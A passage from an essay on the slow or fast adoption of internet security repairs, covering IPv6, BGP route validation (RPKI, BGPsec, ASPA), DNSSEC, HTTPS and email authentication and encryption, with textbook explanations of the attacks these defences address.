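The failures of SHIM6 and DNSSEC illustrate a *coordination barrier*, which arises when a repair is worthwhile only if many independent parties adopt it. A company that wants to rewrite ten million lines of C in a safer language faces a *replacement barrier*. It benefits from each part it finishes, even if its customers and competitors do nothing, but it has a huge amount of work to redo. In the model, *b* is zero, and the company acts when *a* > *c*.

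Liebowitz and Margolis describe the same calculation in a factory. A firm that has already paid for its machines will sensibly keep them, even if newer technology is better, as long as running them costs less than buying and running new ones.

A growing installed base raises both barriers, because more parties have to agree and somebody has to redo more work. If companies agreed to switch, their code would still need rewriting, though a tool that translates it cheaply might solve most of that problem. Lowering the cost is not enough to remove a coordination barrier. If the cost in the first example fell from 3 to 0.5, the threshold would fall to 5 per cent, but with a = 0 the first company to move would still lose.

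### The switch of 1983 and the slow arrival of IPv6

ARPANET's managers overcame the coordination barrier by ordering every computer on the network to change protocols. The original protocol, NCP, was designed for a single uniform network and could not handle the radio and satellite networks that DARPA was building. The specifications for its replacements, TCP and IP, came out in September 1981. On 1 January 1983 the managers permanently disabled NCP, so any computer that had not switched could no longer communicate. Clayton classes this as a global mandate, the first of Ozment and Schechter's six methods.

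ARPANET had only a few hundred computers at the time, which may have made the change easier, but the US Defense Department also paid for the network and could decide who stayed connected. The end of analogue television in the United States suggests that this kind of authority can matter more than size. Television had a vastly larger installed base, yet Congress could make full-power stations end their analogue broadcasts by 12 June 2009 because they needed a federal licence to broadcast.

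Nobody had such authority over the internet when it needed a new version of IP. IPv4, the existing version, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for all the devices people wanted to connect. Engineers published the first specification of its successor, IPv6, in 1995 and a revised standard in 1998. The two versions are incompatible, so a computer with only IPv6 can't communicate directly with one that has only IPv4. Bucknall and colleagues report that IPv6 still serves only about half of internet users. IPv6 was designed mainly to provide more addresses, not to improve security, so its slow adoption is evidence about changing a foundation in general.

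Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, published by the Internet Architecture Board as RFC 8170, attributes the delay in adopting IPv6 to weak incentives. Internet providers and websites could already reach everybody over IPv4, so adding IPv6 brought them almost no benefit. Engineers also found ways to stretch the supply of IPv4 addresses, such as letting many devices share one. These workarounds immediately helped the people who installed them, which weakened the case for IPv6. Tax incentives in Japan and South Korea and legal requirements in Belgium and Singapore were mostly too weak to drive much deployment. Deployment did not increase significantly until a few years after parts of the world had run out of new IPv4 addresses.

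Agreement among competitors also helped. A website that turned on IPv6 before its competitors did risked losing visitors whose equipment handled it badly. So on World IPv6 Day in 2011, large companies turned it on together for what was planned as a one-day trial. Some found no problems and left it on. The following year, at World IPv6 Launch, websites made the change permanent and large internet providers committed to enabling IPv6 for at least 1 per cent of their users.

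Thaler concludes that a transition is easiest when the people who pay for it also benefit from it, and when each of them benefits without waiting for others to switch. The costs include training staff and changing billing systems as well as buying equipment. If the new design is compatible with the old one, people can change at different times. Otherwise, they must either all switch on one day, which is impractical on the modern internet, or run both designs side by side. Running both is expensive, and the old design may continue to spread in the meantime. It also lets an attacker force the use of the weaker protocol by pretending not to understand the stronger one.

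Default settings can make a widely adopted design much easier to change. Explicit Congestion Notification lets a router warn computers that a link is becoming congested before it has to discard data. Early attempts to use it in the 2000s crashed some home routers, and deployment stalled. Linux and Windows servers then began to accept the feature by default when another computer requested it, which carried almost no risk. Among the million most popular websites, support rose from near zero in 2008 to 65 per cent in late 2014. A few software makers had in effect decided for hundreds of thousands of server operators, but routers and ordinary users' computers still had to enable the feature before it was of much use.

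### When lock-in is a mistake

Liebowitz and Margolis object that economists too easily treat the survival of an old design as evidence of a mistake. They distinguish three degrees of *path dependence*, the influence of earlier choices on later ones, using the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats. Path dependence would be first-degree if the formats were equally good, since chance might have decided the winner but the result would have done no harm. It would be second-degree if Betamax turned out to be better but nobody could have known that when people were choosing. Buyers might then regret the result, but they would have chosen sensibly given what they knew.

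Only third-degree path dependence involves a mistake that people could have avoided. Betamax's loss to VHS would qualify only if somebody knew, or could have found out, that Betamax was better, and there was a feasible way to get people to choose it. If switching would cost more than it is worth, including the expense of persuading and organising people, they are right to keep what they have, even if they would have been better off starting with something else.

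Liebowitz and Margolis think such mistakes are rare, because anyone who knows of a better technology can usually profit by promoting it. They compare Arthur's two technologies to two sites for a new town. The owner of the site with better prospects can offer the first firms low rents and recover the money when later arrivals make the land more valuable. Similarly, the owner of a patented technology can sell it cheaply at first. The history of video recorders supports their view. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS tapes could record for longer, and VHS machines were outselling Betamax within months of arriving in 1977. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had switched to VHS. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued in an earlier article that the evidence for the superiority of the Dvorak keyboard was poor.

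Their argument is weaker for the internet, because nobody owns TCP/IP or BGP. A company that paid others to adopt a secure version could not recover the money by charging later users. Anderson and Moore also compare people who run insecure machines to polluters, because much of the harm falls on others. Avoidable mistakes should therefore be more common among open protocols than among video formats.

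The objection still affects which flaws can serve as a warning. TCP's designers could hardly have known that Berkeley's programmers would rely on its starting numbers for security, so that weakness began as second-degree path dependence. After Bellovin published an easy fix in 1989, software makers who kept predictable numbers had much less excuse. Insecure routing remained second-degree for longer because nobody had a workable defence.

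Premise 2 still holds, since a design can be hard to change whether or not anyone was wrong to choose it. But developers can build in protection only against problems that somebody can foresee, in AI as in protocols. For other problems, making the design easy to change is more useful. Thaler recommends that designers plan for a protocol's eventual replacement and test the mechanism for it, because unused mechanisms tend to fail. HTTP messages carried a version number so that the protocol could change, but many programs ignored or misread it because new versions were so rare. To prevent this kind of failure, some web browsers now send meaningless values when they open an encrypted connection, so that any server unable to handle unfamiliar values fails early, while its makers can still fix it.

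## Repairs that need many networks to cooperate: routing, domain names and web encryption

Premise 3, that repair was slow, partial and costly, fits some protocols much better than others. Web encryption took almost twenty years to become common but now protects nearly every page people load. Most internet routes now have protection against the simplest false announcements, but few have any against a forged path. Signatures for domain names, specified in 2005, still cover only a small minority of domains.

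### How a false route spreads

Every network on the internet has a number. In an example based on one in *Securing BGP ASAP*, by Furuness, Morris and colleagues, network 777 holds all the addresses that begin with 1.2. Engineers call this block a *prefix* and write it as 1.2.0.0/16. Network 777 pays network 2, its *provider*, to connect it to the rest of the internet. Networks 2 and 3 are *peers*, which means they exchange traffic free of charge. Network 13 is a small customer of both. Normally 777 announces its prefix to 2, which passes the announcement to 3 with the path 2–777.

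Suppose network 13 now announces to network 3 that it holds 1.2.0.0/16 itself. Network 3 now has two routes and picks the false one, which is shorter. It would probably have picked that route anyway, because networks usually consider money before length, and customers pay for the traffic they receive, unlike peers. Traffic from 3 to 777 now goes to 13, which can read, alter or discard it.

Network 13 can do more damage by announcing only the addresses that begin with 1.2.3, written 1.2.3.0/24. Routers use the most specific route they have, so even network 2, which is directly connected to 777, would send traffic for those addresses to 13. IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) describes a similar incident on 24 February 2008, when Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a more specific route to YouTube's addresses. Pakistan Telecom's provider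 passed the announcement on, and for about two hours YouTube's traffic from around the world went to Pakistan.

### Checking who may announce an address

The main defence is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system of signed records of who holds which addresses. Network 777 can publish a Route Origin Authorization, a record stating that only 777 may announce 1.2.0.0/16 and that nobody may announce a smaller part of it. Other networks download these records and check the announcements they receive against them, a process called *origin validation*.

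*Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the three possible results. An announcement is valid if a record matches it, invalid if a record covers the addresses but none allows that network to announce a block of that size, and unknown if no record covers the addresses. Both of network 13's announcements are invalid, so network 3 can reject them, but it still has to accept unknown routes.

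Origin validation needs little coordination. Network 777 can publish its record without changing its routers, and network 3 can check the record whether or not network 2 takes part. BGP messages stay the same. Progress was still slow. Engineers began work on RPKI in 2006, and the regional registries that hand out addresses issued the first certificates in 2011. Records first covered a majority of IPv4 routes on 1 May 2024 (Madory, 2024, *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*).

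Coverage then rose quickly. IPinfo, a company that sells data about internet addresses, found that 70.3 per cent of about 1.6 million announced prefixes were valid in September 2026, up from 54.0 per cent a year earlier. The share was 65.0 per cent when counted by IPv4 addresses. China accounted for almost 60 per cent of the year's gain in addresses. According to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*, China's national registry published records for the country's main internet providers, which raised coverage from 4 to 81 per cent of Chinese routes in about three and a half months. Outside China, the share of addresses in valid routes rose by only five percentage points, slightly less than in the previous year.

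China's example suggests that much of the earlier delay had little to do with engineering. Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the addresses that still had no records. They judged that the address holders could protect nearly half of the uncovered IPv4 prefixes, and over 70 per cent of the IPv6 ones, with minimal technical effort.

Publishing records helps only if other networks reject the announcements that contradict them. *RoVista+* (Chung, 2026) reports a test of this on 21,827 networks. The researchers announced addresses of their own, published a record that made the announcement invalid, and watched which networks lost contact with those addresses. In the test, 2,942 networks, or 13 per cent, were protected, and 1,127 did their own filtering. The true level of protection is probably higher, because the researchers showed the record to one checking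 server at a time and could have missed a network whose providers use different servers.

A few large networks can protect many others, because an invalid route has few ways to spread once they reject it. IPinfo looked at the routers that supply data to two public monitoring projects and found that a typical valid prefix was visible to 596 of them and a typical invalid one to two. Tian and colleagues traced the paths that traffic took towards IPv6 prefixes with an invalid announcement. Where an acceptable route led to a different network, 89 to 97 per cent of the traces whose direction they could determine followed the acceptable route.

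This is good evidence that filtering works, but most of the rejected routes are not attacks. On 30 June 2026, Tian and colleagues found 3,838 IPv6 prefixes with invalid announcements. For two-thirds of them, the same network also announced a larger, acceptable block containing the prefix, which suggests a mistake in the network's own records or settings.

### Forged paths

Origin validation checks only the last network on the path. Network 13 can get past it by announcing 1.2.0.0/16 with the path 13–777, as if it had a direct link to 777. The record allows 777 to announce the prefix, so the route is valid. The false link makes the path one step longer, so some networks are less likely to choose it, but network 3 would still prefer it because 13 is its customer. Furuness and colleagues simulated both attacks with the level of filtering researchers had already measured. The forged path attracted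 more traffic than a plain false claim to the same prefix, so they expect attackers to switch to it.

Network 13 could also cause trouble by announcing a path that really exists. Suppose it learns the route 2–777 from network 2 and passes it on to network 3 as 13–2–777. A small customer is then carrying traffic between two large networks. This is called a *route leak*. It is often accidental and can overwhelm the customer's links.

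BGPsec, an extension to BGP, uses signatures to protect against forged paths. When network 777 announces its prefix to network 2, it signs the announcement together with the number 2. Network 2 then adds its own signature, which covers the earlier one and the number of the next network. Network 13 cannot forge the path 13–777, because 777 never signed an announcement addressed to 13. BGPsec does not stop route leaks, because every signature in a leaked route would be genuine.

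BGPsec works only if every network on the path takes part. A router that does not support it discards the signatures, so networks further along receive an ordinary, unsigned announcement. Networks that have adopted BGPsec must therefore keep accepting unsigned routes.

In *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013) calculated how much protection early adopters would get. They simulated attacks on a map of 39,056 networks, assuming that origin validation was already in place everywhere. In each attack, one network falsely claimed a direct link to its target. They measured the average share of other networks that still chose a legitimate route to the target.

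Without any path signatures, the share was already at least 60 per cent, largely because the forged path is one step longer than the attacker's plain claim. The value of adding signatures depended on how operators ranked a signed route against a cheaper or shorter one. In a survey of 100 operators, 10 per cent said they would put security first, 20 per cent after cost, and 41 per cent after both cost and path length. The rest did not answer.

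Lychev and colleagues calculated the largest share of networks that could avoid the attacker under each ranking, whichever networks adopted signatures. Nearly all could do so if everybody put security first. At most 89 per cent could if security came after cost, and at most 75 per cent could under the most popular ranking. Under that ranking, signatures could protect at most another 15 per cent of networks, even if everyone adopted them.

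In one example from Lychev and colleagues, a web-hosting company had a signed, direct route to Level 3, a very large network that was its provider. An attacker falsely claimed a link to Level 3, and the false route reached the company through a peer. This route was four steps long and unsigned, but the company did not have to pay to use it, so an operator that ranked cost above security would switch to it. They call this a *protocol downgrade attack*.

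Because of such attacks, starting adoption with the largest networks does little good. When the 13 largest networks and all their small customers adopted signatures, about 20 per cent of all networks were secure. But unless operators put security first, the average share of networks that reached these secure destinations safely rose by less than 0.2 percentage points. Most networks pay to reach the largest ones, so they preferred the attacker's cheaper route. Those that kept their signed routes would mostly have been safe anyway. Starting instead with the 13 largest networks in the next tier gained only about one percentage point.

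Partial adoption could even do harm. In another example, the company that connected a Polish internet provider to the wider internet switched to a signed route three steps longer than its old one. The Polish provider, which had not adopted signatures, then chose the attacker's route because it now appeared shorter.

These results come from a simplified model of routing and from operators' guesses about a protocol that nobody had used. However, adding more than 550,000 possible missing links to the map did not change the main trends. The results cast doubt on the cascade of adoption that Chan and colleagues had simulated, because later networks have little reason to join if signatures barely improve security at first.

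The internet's standards body published BGPsec in 2017. *BGPsec* (2025), an article on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, reported no production use and no known hardware router that supported it. The article tested five experimental software versions and found that a message from one crashed another. BGPsec also needs a lot of computing power, so the weak protection it gives early adopters may not be the only reason networks haven't adopted it.

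### Lists of providers

A newer scheme, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), works without changing BGP messages. Each network publishes a signed list of its providers in RPKI. Network 777 lists only 2, and network 2 publishes a record that it has no providers. When 13 sends 3 the path 13–777, network 3 rejects the route because 13 is not one of 777's providers. It also rejects the leaked path 13–2–777, because 2 has no providers and so should not have sent the route up to 13. Network 3 can make these checks even if no other network does.

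Gaps appear where a record is missing. Suppose 777 has another provider, network 4, which has published nothing. Network 13 can announce the path 13–4–777. The step from 777 to 4 matches 777's list, and network 3 cannot check whether 13 is a provider of 4. The current draft standard, *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, 2026), recommends treating such unknown paths like valid ones. It also leaves providers able to forge paths to their own customers undetected, but describes this as unrealistic because the customers could sue or leave.

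Experts disagree about whether ASPA will succeed. In simulations by Furuness and colleagues, it gave significant protection even when only some networks used it and none of the largest did. Once about 20 per cent of networks had adopted it, attackers did better by claiming a longer path, such as 13–4–777, than a direct one, such as 13–777. APNIC's *BGP topics from IETF 126* (2026) is more sceptical. Its author remembers equally confident assurances about earlier schemes that failed, and worries that incomplete records are too ambiguous for operators to rely on. The author also accepts that manufacturers may just be waiting for a final standard, since ASPA is still a draft after almost ten years.

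Recent growth supports the optimists. At the start of 2026 about 0.5 per cent of networks had published a list, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). Zhang (2026), in *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*, counted 4,136 networks with lists on 16 November, just over 5 per cent of the more than 75,000 on the internet. But nine of the fifteen networks that others most often named as a provider had not published one. In July the only routers that could check the lists ran open-source software, which means far fewer networks can be using the lists than publishing them.

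### Signatures for domain names

To find the address of www.bank.example, a computer queries a *resolver*, which its internet provider usually runs. The resolver queries one of the root servers at the top of the domain name system, which refers it to the servers for .example. Those refer it to the bank's own server, which supplies the address. The resolver then stores the answer and gives it to any other computer that requests it.

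An attacker can try to send the resolver a false answer before the real one arrives. Each question carries a number between 0 and 65,535, and the resolver accepts the first answer that repeats it. An attacker who gets 100 answers in first, each with a different number, has about a 1 in 655 chance of success. This risk seemed tolerable because, after a failed attempt, the resolver stored the real answer and did not ask again for hours. But in 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky showed that an attacker could keep asking about new, made-up names, such as 1.bank.example and 2.bank.example, and put a false address for the bank's own server in every forged answer. About 450 attempts would then give an even chance of redirecting all of the resolver's customers.

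DNSSEC detects the forgery with a chain of signatures. The bank signs its address with a private key and publishes the matching public key. Since an attacker could publish a key too, the operator of .example signs a fingerprint of the bank's key, and the operator of the root signs a fingerprint of the key for .example. The resolver already has the root's public key, so it can check each signature in turn from the root down. A forged address fails the final check. An attacker cannot leave the signature out, because .example also provides signed proof of which domains have no key.

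A bank that signed its domain in 2006 would have gained almost nothing. The root was not signed until 2010 and .com was not signed until 2011, so resolvers could not follow a chain of signatures from the root to the bank's domain, and few resolvers checked signatures anyway. A domain owner who signs today protects many users immediately, because Google's public resolver, one of the largest, has checked signatures since 2013.

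Most owners still don't sign, partly because other defences have reduced the benefit. In 2008 software makers responded to Kaminsky's attack by making resolvers send each question from a random port, one of about 65,000 numbered channels on a computer. An attacker who cannot see the question now has to guess among up to four billion combinations. HTTPS also helps because a visitor sent to a false address will usually get a warning that the server cannot prove it belongs to the bank. But an attacker who can read the question doesn't need to guess, and one who controls a domain's answers may be able to trick a certificate company into vouching for the false server.

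Signing can also make a site unreachable for some users, which the owner notices at once. This happens when a signature expires or a key does not match its fingerprint, because those users' resolvers then treat the real address as a forgery. In 2021 the messaging company Slack tried to introduce DNSSEC and became unreachable for some of its customers for about a day.

Bucknall and colleagues' single-digit adoption figure for 2026 appears to be a share of domains, since it comes from a tracker that counts signatures under each ending, such as .com. Adoption varies widely between endings, and modest discounts to a few sellers have raised it more than years of advice to millions of owners. The registries for the Netherlands and Sweden gave discounts to companies that sell domain names if they signed the names correctly. By 2017 about half of the domains ending in .nl and .se had signatures,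 compared with about 1 per cent of those ending in .com.

### Encryption on the web

On an open wireless network, plain HTTP let anybody nearby see which pages a visitor read and what they typed. It also exposed *cookies*, the small pieces of data a browser sends with each request to show that a user has logged in. Many sites encrypted the login page but not the pages after it, so their cookies could still be intercepted. In 2010 a free browser extension called Firesheep let people with no technical skill copy cookies from others on the same network and take over their Facebook accounts.

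HTTPS sends HTTP messages over an encrypted connection. Before sending anything private, the browser checks the server's *certificate*, a statement signed by a company the browser trusts that the server's public key belongs to the domain. The browser and server then agree on secret keys. Someone watching the connection can usually still tell which site a person visits, but cannot read or alter the pages.

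Netscape created the encryption behind HTTPS in the mid-1990s, and the HTTPS specification followed in 2000. For years, websites used HTTPS mostly for payments, because the card industry required it. Bucknall and colleagues report that half of the most popular websites still used HTTP by default in 2017, and that most smaller ones did not support HTTPS at all. Certificates cost money, and even experts found them hard to install correctly.

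But the change was quick once it began. According to Google, HTTPS accounted for 30 to 45 per cent of page loads in its Chrome browser in 2015 and 95 to 99 per cent by about 2020. When Google reviewed the share in October 2025, it had barely changed since. Popular sites account for more page loads, so the share of all websites that use HTTPS would be lower.

In late 2015 a nonprofit certificate authority called Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates without human involvement. A program on the web server requests a certificate, proves that it controls the domain, for example by placing a specified file on the site, and later renews the certificate automatically. In January 2017 Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they collected passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. The US government had also told federal agencies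 to use HTTPS on all their public websites by the end of 2016.

The government's order probably had the smallest direct effect, because federal sites receive only a tiny share of web traffic. Chrome's warnings cannot explain the early growth, because about half of page loads in Firefox, a rival browser, already used HTTPS when the first labels appeared in January 2017. Free certificates cannot explain all of the growth, since much of the traffic goes to a few very large companies that could easily afford to pay for certificates. Google and Facebook had switched their main services before Let's Encrypt existed. Browser makers gave sites another reason to switch in 2015, when they offered a faster version of HTTP only over encrypted connections.

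Free certificates and browser warnings were probably both necessary to get smaller sites to adopt encryption, though no experiment separates their effects. Owners who saw no reason to encrypt their sites would not have done so just because certificates were free. Browser makers would have struggled to justify a warning on every unencrypted page if millions of small sites had to pay to remove it.

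HTTPS was also vulnerable to a downgrade attack. Browsers used to try plain HTTP first, so an attacker on the same network could intercept that request and keep the visitor on an unencrypted copy of the site. Since 2012, a site has been able to require browsers to use only HTTPS on future visits, and browser makers include a list of sites that must use HTTPS from the first visit. Each site can therefore protect its own visitors from this attack without waiting for other sites.

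### Why the web succeeded

Repairs have spread furthest where an adopter depends on the fewest other parties. A website that adopted HTTPS protected its visitors the same day, because their browsers already supported it. Origin validation protects an address holder only if other networks check the holder's record, but checks by a few large networks can protect most of the internet. BGPsec requires every network on a path to take part, and nobody uses it.

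Few domain owners use DNSSEC, even though they can now benefit from it without waiting for anybody else, because its chain of signatures is in place and large resolvers check it. An unsigned domain still works for every visitor, and a mistake in signing can make a domain unreachable, so owners have little reason to sign. On the web, a handful of browser makers reversed those incentives by showing visitors when a site was unencrypted, which embarrassed its owner. At about the same time, Let's Encrypt removed most of the cost of adding encryption.

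HTTPS is therefore an exception to premise 3. It reached nearly everyone without replacing HTTP, and most of the growth happened in about five years. Adoption stayed low for a long time before that, mainly because most site owners had little to gain from encryption while certificates were expensive and browsers treated unencrypted pages as normal.

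## Adding authentication and encryption to email

Email fits premise 3 better than the web does. Engineers have been adding protections to it for decades while the old system kept running, so upgraded mail servers must still exchange messages with servers that lack the upgrades. Most protections therefore make allowances for unprotected mail, and attackers can exploit those allowances. Most email is now encrypted as it travels between servers, and a company can get large providers to block messages that forge its exact address. But few people encrypt their messages end to end, and criminals have other ways to pose as a trusted sender.

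### Why SMTP accepts any sender

Mail servers pass messages to each other using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Postel, 1982) states that SMTP's objective is to transfer mail reliably and efficiently. The protocol included no way to check who had sent a message.

Suppose Alice works for a supplier and Bob pays its invoices. A criminal who owns the domain attacker.example connects to Bob's mail server and sends these lines:

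```
MAIL FROM:<billing@attacker.example>
RCPT TO:<bob@company.example>
DATA
From: Alice <alice@supplier.example>
To: Bob <bob@company.example>
Subject: New bank details

Please pay this month's invoice to our new account.
.
```

The first two lines work like an envelope, giving the server an address for error reports and the recipient's address. Everything after DATA is the letter inside, including the "From" line that Bob will see, and the full stop marks the end. SMTP does not require the error-report address and the "From" address to match, or either to belong to the person sending the message. According to a draft revision of the standard, *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2024), even fairly casual users can deceive a naive recipient this way.

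Entering someone else's address as the sender also has legitimate uses. An assistant writes on behalf of a manager, a shop hires a company to send its newsletter, and a mailing list forwards its members' messages. For this reason, Klensin calls efforts to stop people from entering other people's addresses "largely misguided". Anyone adding authentication to email had to block criminals without blocking these legitimate senders, although SMTP treats both identically.

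### Three checks on the forged message

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the domain in the envelope's MAIL FROM address. A domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and Bob's server checks whether the machine connecting to it is on that list. If the criminal had put Alice's address in MAIL FROM, the check would have failed, and Bob's server could have refused the message before receiving its text. But the criminal used attacker.example, whose list includes the criminal's server, so the message passes, and Bob's mail program probably won't show him the MAIL FROM address.

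With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server digitally signs the text and some of the header lines on behalf of a domain, and Bob's server looks up that domain's public key to check the signature. A valid signature proves that the domain's owner vouched for the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. However, the signing domain doesn't have to match the one in the "From" line, so the criminal can sign as attacker.example and pass again. The criminal could also leave the message unsigned, because DKIM gives Bob's server no way to check whether Alice's company signs all its mail. Servers normally treat a message with an invalid signature like an unsigned one.

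DMARC protects the domain in the "From" line. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) specifies that a message passes only if it has passed SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one Bob sees. A subdomain such as mail.supplier.example normally counts as a match. The forged message passed SPF and DKIM for attacker.example, which doesn't match, so it fails DMARC.

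Alice's company can publish one of three policies for messages that fail the checks. With "reject", it asks other servers to refuse them. With "quarantine", it asks servers to treat them as suspicious, which usually means putting them in the spam folder. With "none", it expresses no preference. Bob's server makes the final decision. The company can also request reports on all mail that uses its name. It can start with "none", use the reports to find legitimate services that it forgot to authorise, and switch to "reject" only after fixing them. This lets it tighten security while the system keeps delivering mail.

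DMARC cannot stop a criminal who registers supp1ier.example, with a 1 in place of the l, and sets up all three checks for it correctly. It also cannot stop a message from a free webmail account whose owner has entered "Alice" as the display name, which may be all that Bob sees on his phone. Herr and Levine explicitly exclude both tricks from DMARC's scope.

DMARC became a formal standard only in May 2026, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, published the version edited by Herr and Levine as a proposed standard. The first specification, published in 2015, was informational, according to SIDN's *DMARC is now a formal internet standard for e-mail security*.

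### How forwarding and mailing lists break the checks

Suppose the real Alice writes to Bob at his old university address, which forwards his mail to his company. Bob's server receives the message from the university's server, which is not on her company's list, so SPF fails. Her DKIM signature usually remains valid, because simple forwarding doesn't change the message. But if Alice writes to a mailing list that adds a footer or a subject tag, her signature fails too. The mailing list can sign the message only for its own domain, which doesn't match hers, so her genuine message fails DMARC, as the forgery did.

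This caused widespread trouble in April 2014, when Yahoo and then AOL adopted "reject" policies after spammers impersonated their users. When a Yahoo user wrote to a mailing list, many subscribers' servers rejected the message. A list's software can treat such rejections as signs of dead addresses and unsubscribe the intended recipients.

Herr and Levine therefore advise against "reject" for domains whose users might write to mailing lists. They also say that receiving servers must not refuse a message solely because of that policy. They concede that few servers make such allowances and that their advice is unlikely to change this. Mailing lists have adapted by falsifying the "From" line to pass a check that engineers introduced to prevent such falsification. They replace the author's address, so that bob@example.com may become bob=example.com@user.somelist.example.

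The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), which the IETF published as an experiment in 2019, was supposed to make this unnecessary. Before changing Alice's message, the list's server would sign a record that the message had passed the checks on arrival. Any later forwarder would add its own signed record. Bob's server could then follow the chain back and accept the message even though it now failed DMARC.

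But a criminal can also run a mail server and sign a false record that a message from Alice had passed authentication. Bob's server can verify who signed the record but not whether it is true, so it has to know which intermediaries are honest. Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, report that even the early adopters relied on fixed lists of trusted intermediaries, which could not keep up with the many, changing forwarders on the internet. ARC also did not record what an intermediary had changed, so Bob's server could not tell a harmless footer from a new bank account number.

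In April 2026 the IETF's DMARC working group took up Adams and Levine's proposal to retire ARC and carry its useful parts over into DKIM2, a successor to DKIM that is still in development. DKIM2 would sign the source and destination of each message, which should also make it harder for criminals to resend one validly signed message to thousands of other people.

### Encryption between mail servers

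SMTP originally sent every message unencrypted. Since 1999, an extension called STARTTLS has let servers encrypt the connection. The sending server connects without encryption, and the receiving server replies with a list of features it supports. If the list includes STARTTLS, the two servers try to set up an encrypted connection. If STARTTLS is missing or the attempt fails, the sender normally transmits the message unencrypted. Engineers call this *opportunistic* encryption. It needs little coordination, because two servers can use it as soon as both support it, and mail to older servers still arrives.

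The offer to encrypt is sent unencrypted, so an attacker who controls part of the route can delete the word STARTTLS from the list. The sending server then treats the other server as too old to support encryption and sends the message in the clear, without warning Alice or Bob. An attacker can also pose as the receiving server, because many senders accept any certificate, or none.

*Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2015) reports evidence of this interference from a study of the mail servers of the million most popular web domains and more than a year of connections to and from Gmail. In seven countries, more than 20 per cent of messages to Gmail arrived unencrypted because of network tampering. In Tunisia, the share was 96 per cent. Some of the tampering may not have been espionage, since certain firewalls overwrite the word STARTTLS so that a company can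 inspect its own mail.

The study also found that the biggest providers protected email much better than everyone else. In April 2015, 80 per cent of the messages Gmail sent to other providers were encrypted, as were 60 per cent of those it received. Both shares had risen quickly, mainly because a few large providers had turned encryption on. Of the popular domains with mail servers, 82 per cent supported encryption, but only 35 per cent had a certificate that would let a sender confirm it had reached the right server.

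By 2020 Google was reporting that about 90 per cent of Gmail's traffic with other providers was encrypted in each direction. *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* (Klensin and Murchison, 2026) describes opportunistic encryption as widely used, but many servers still cannot encrypt or are configured not to. The statement therefore requires sending servers to encrypt whenever the receiver supports it, but also requires receiving servers to be able to accept unencrypted mail.

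Two newer protocols let a domain ask senders to require encryption. With MTA-STS, Bob's company publishes a policy on a secure website, listing its mail servers and asking senders to deliver only over an encrypted connection with a valid certificate. The sending server stores the policy, so if an attacker later deletes the word STARTTLS, the server withholds the message instead of sending it unencrypted. An attacker can still force the server to send unencrypted mail by blocking its first attempt to fetch the policy.

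DANE avoids this gap by publishing details of the mail server's certificate in the domain name system, signed with DNSSEC. *Email Security*, a set of course notes from Portland State University, rates DANE as stronger than MTA-STS for this reason. But DANE works only for domains that use DNSSEC, and most do not, so slow progress in securing the domain name system has also slowed progress in securing email. Klensin and Murchison report that support for both protocols is growing, though neither is compulsory.

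### Why end-to-end encryption stayed rare

Even a perfectly encrypted connection protects a message only between one server and the next. Each server, including the one run by Bob's email provider, decrypts the message and can read it. To prevent this, Alice has to encrypt the message before it leaves her computer. In 1991, Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that does this. It encrypts the message with Bob's public key, so only Bob's private key can decrypt it. The mail servers don't need to change. Yet, according to Klensin and Murchison, the vast majority of email still has no such protection.

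Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar tested one possible reason in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999). They gave PGP 5.0, which had a graphical interface and a reputation for being easy to use, to twelve people who had experience with email but not with public-key encryption. Each participant played a political campaign volunteer who had to sign and encrypt a secret plan and send it to five teammates. They had 90 minutes to create a pair of keys, publish their own public key, obtain their teammates' keys and use the right ones to send the message.

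Only four of the twelve participants sent a correctly signed and encrypted message. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted. Seven used their own public keys to encrypt messages, so their teammates could not read them. Whitten and Tygar concluded that security software needs a higher standard of usability than ordinary software, because users may not notice a mistake until it is too late to undo it.

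A study of twelve people using one program for the first time can't by itself explain decades of low adoption. PGP also requires coordination, because Alice can't send Bob an encrypted message until he has created a pair of keys and she has obtained the public one. Privacy Guides' *Email Security* (2025) describes Web Key Directory, which lets mail programs fetch public keys automatically, but Bob still has to create his keys first. A rival standard, S/MIME, relies on certificates that can be expensive and troublesome to get. With either method, someone who steals Bob's private key can read all the old messages encrypted to him with the matching public key. If Bob loses the private key, he can't read them himself. His provider also can't search his encrypted mail or scan it for spam.

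By April 2016, WhatsApp had turned on end-to-end encryption for more than a billion users. It could do this because it controlled the software at both ends, so users' phones could create and exchange keys automatically. Nobody could do the same for email, because the sender and recipient may use different providers and mail programs.

### Rules from the largest providers

Sender authentication spread much faster once a few large email providers required it. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo introduced rules for bulk senders, which Google defined as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders had to use SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC policy, and make sure the domain in the "From" line matched one they had authenticated. They also had to let people unsubscribe with one click and keep spam complaints below 0.3 per cent. Microsoft adopted similar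 authentication rules for its consumer email services in May 2025.

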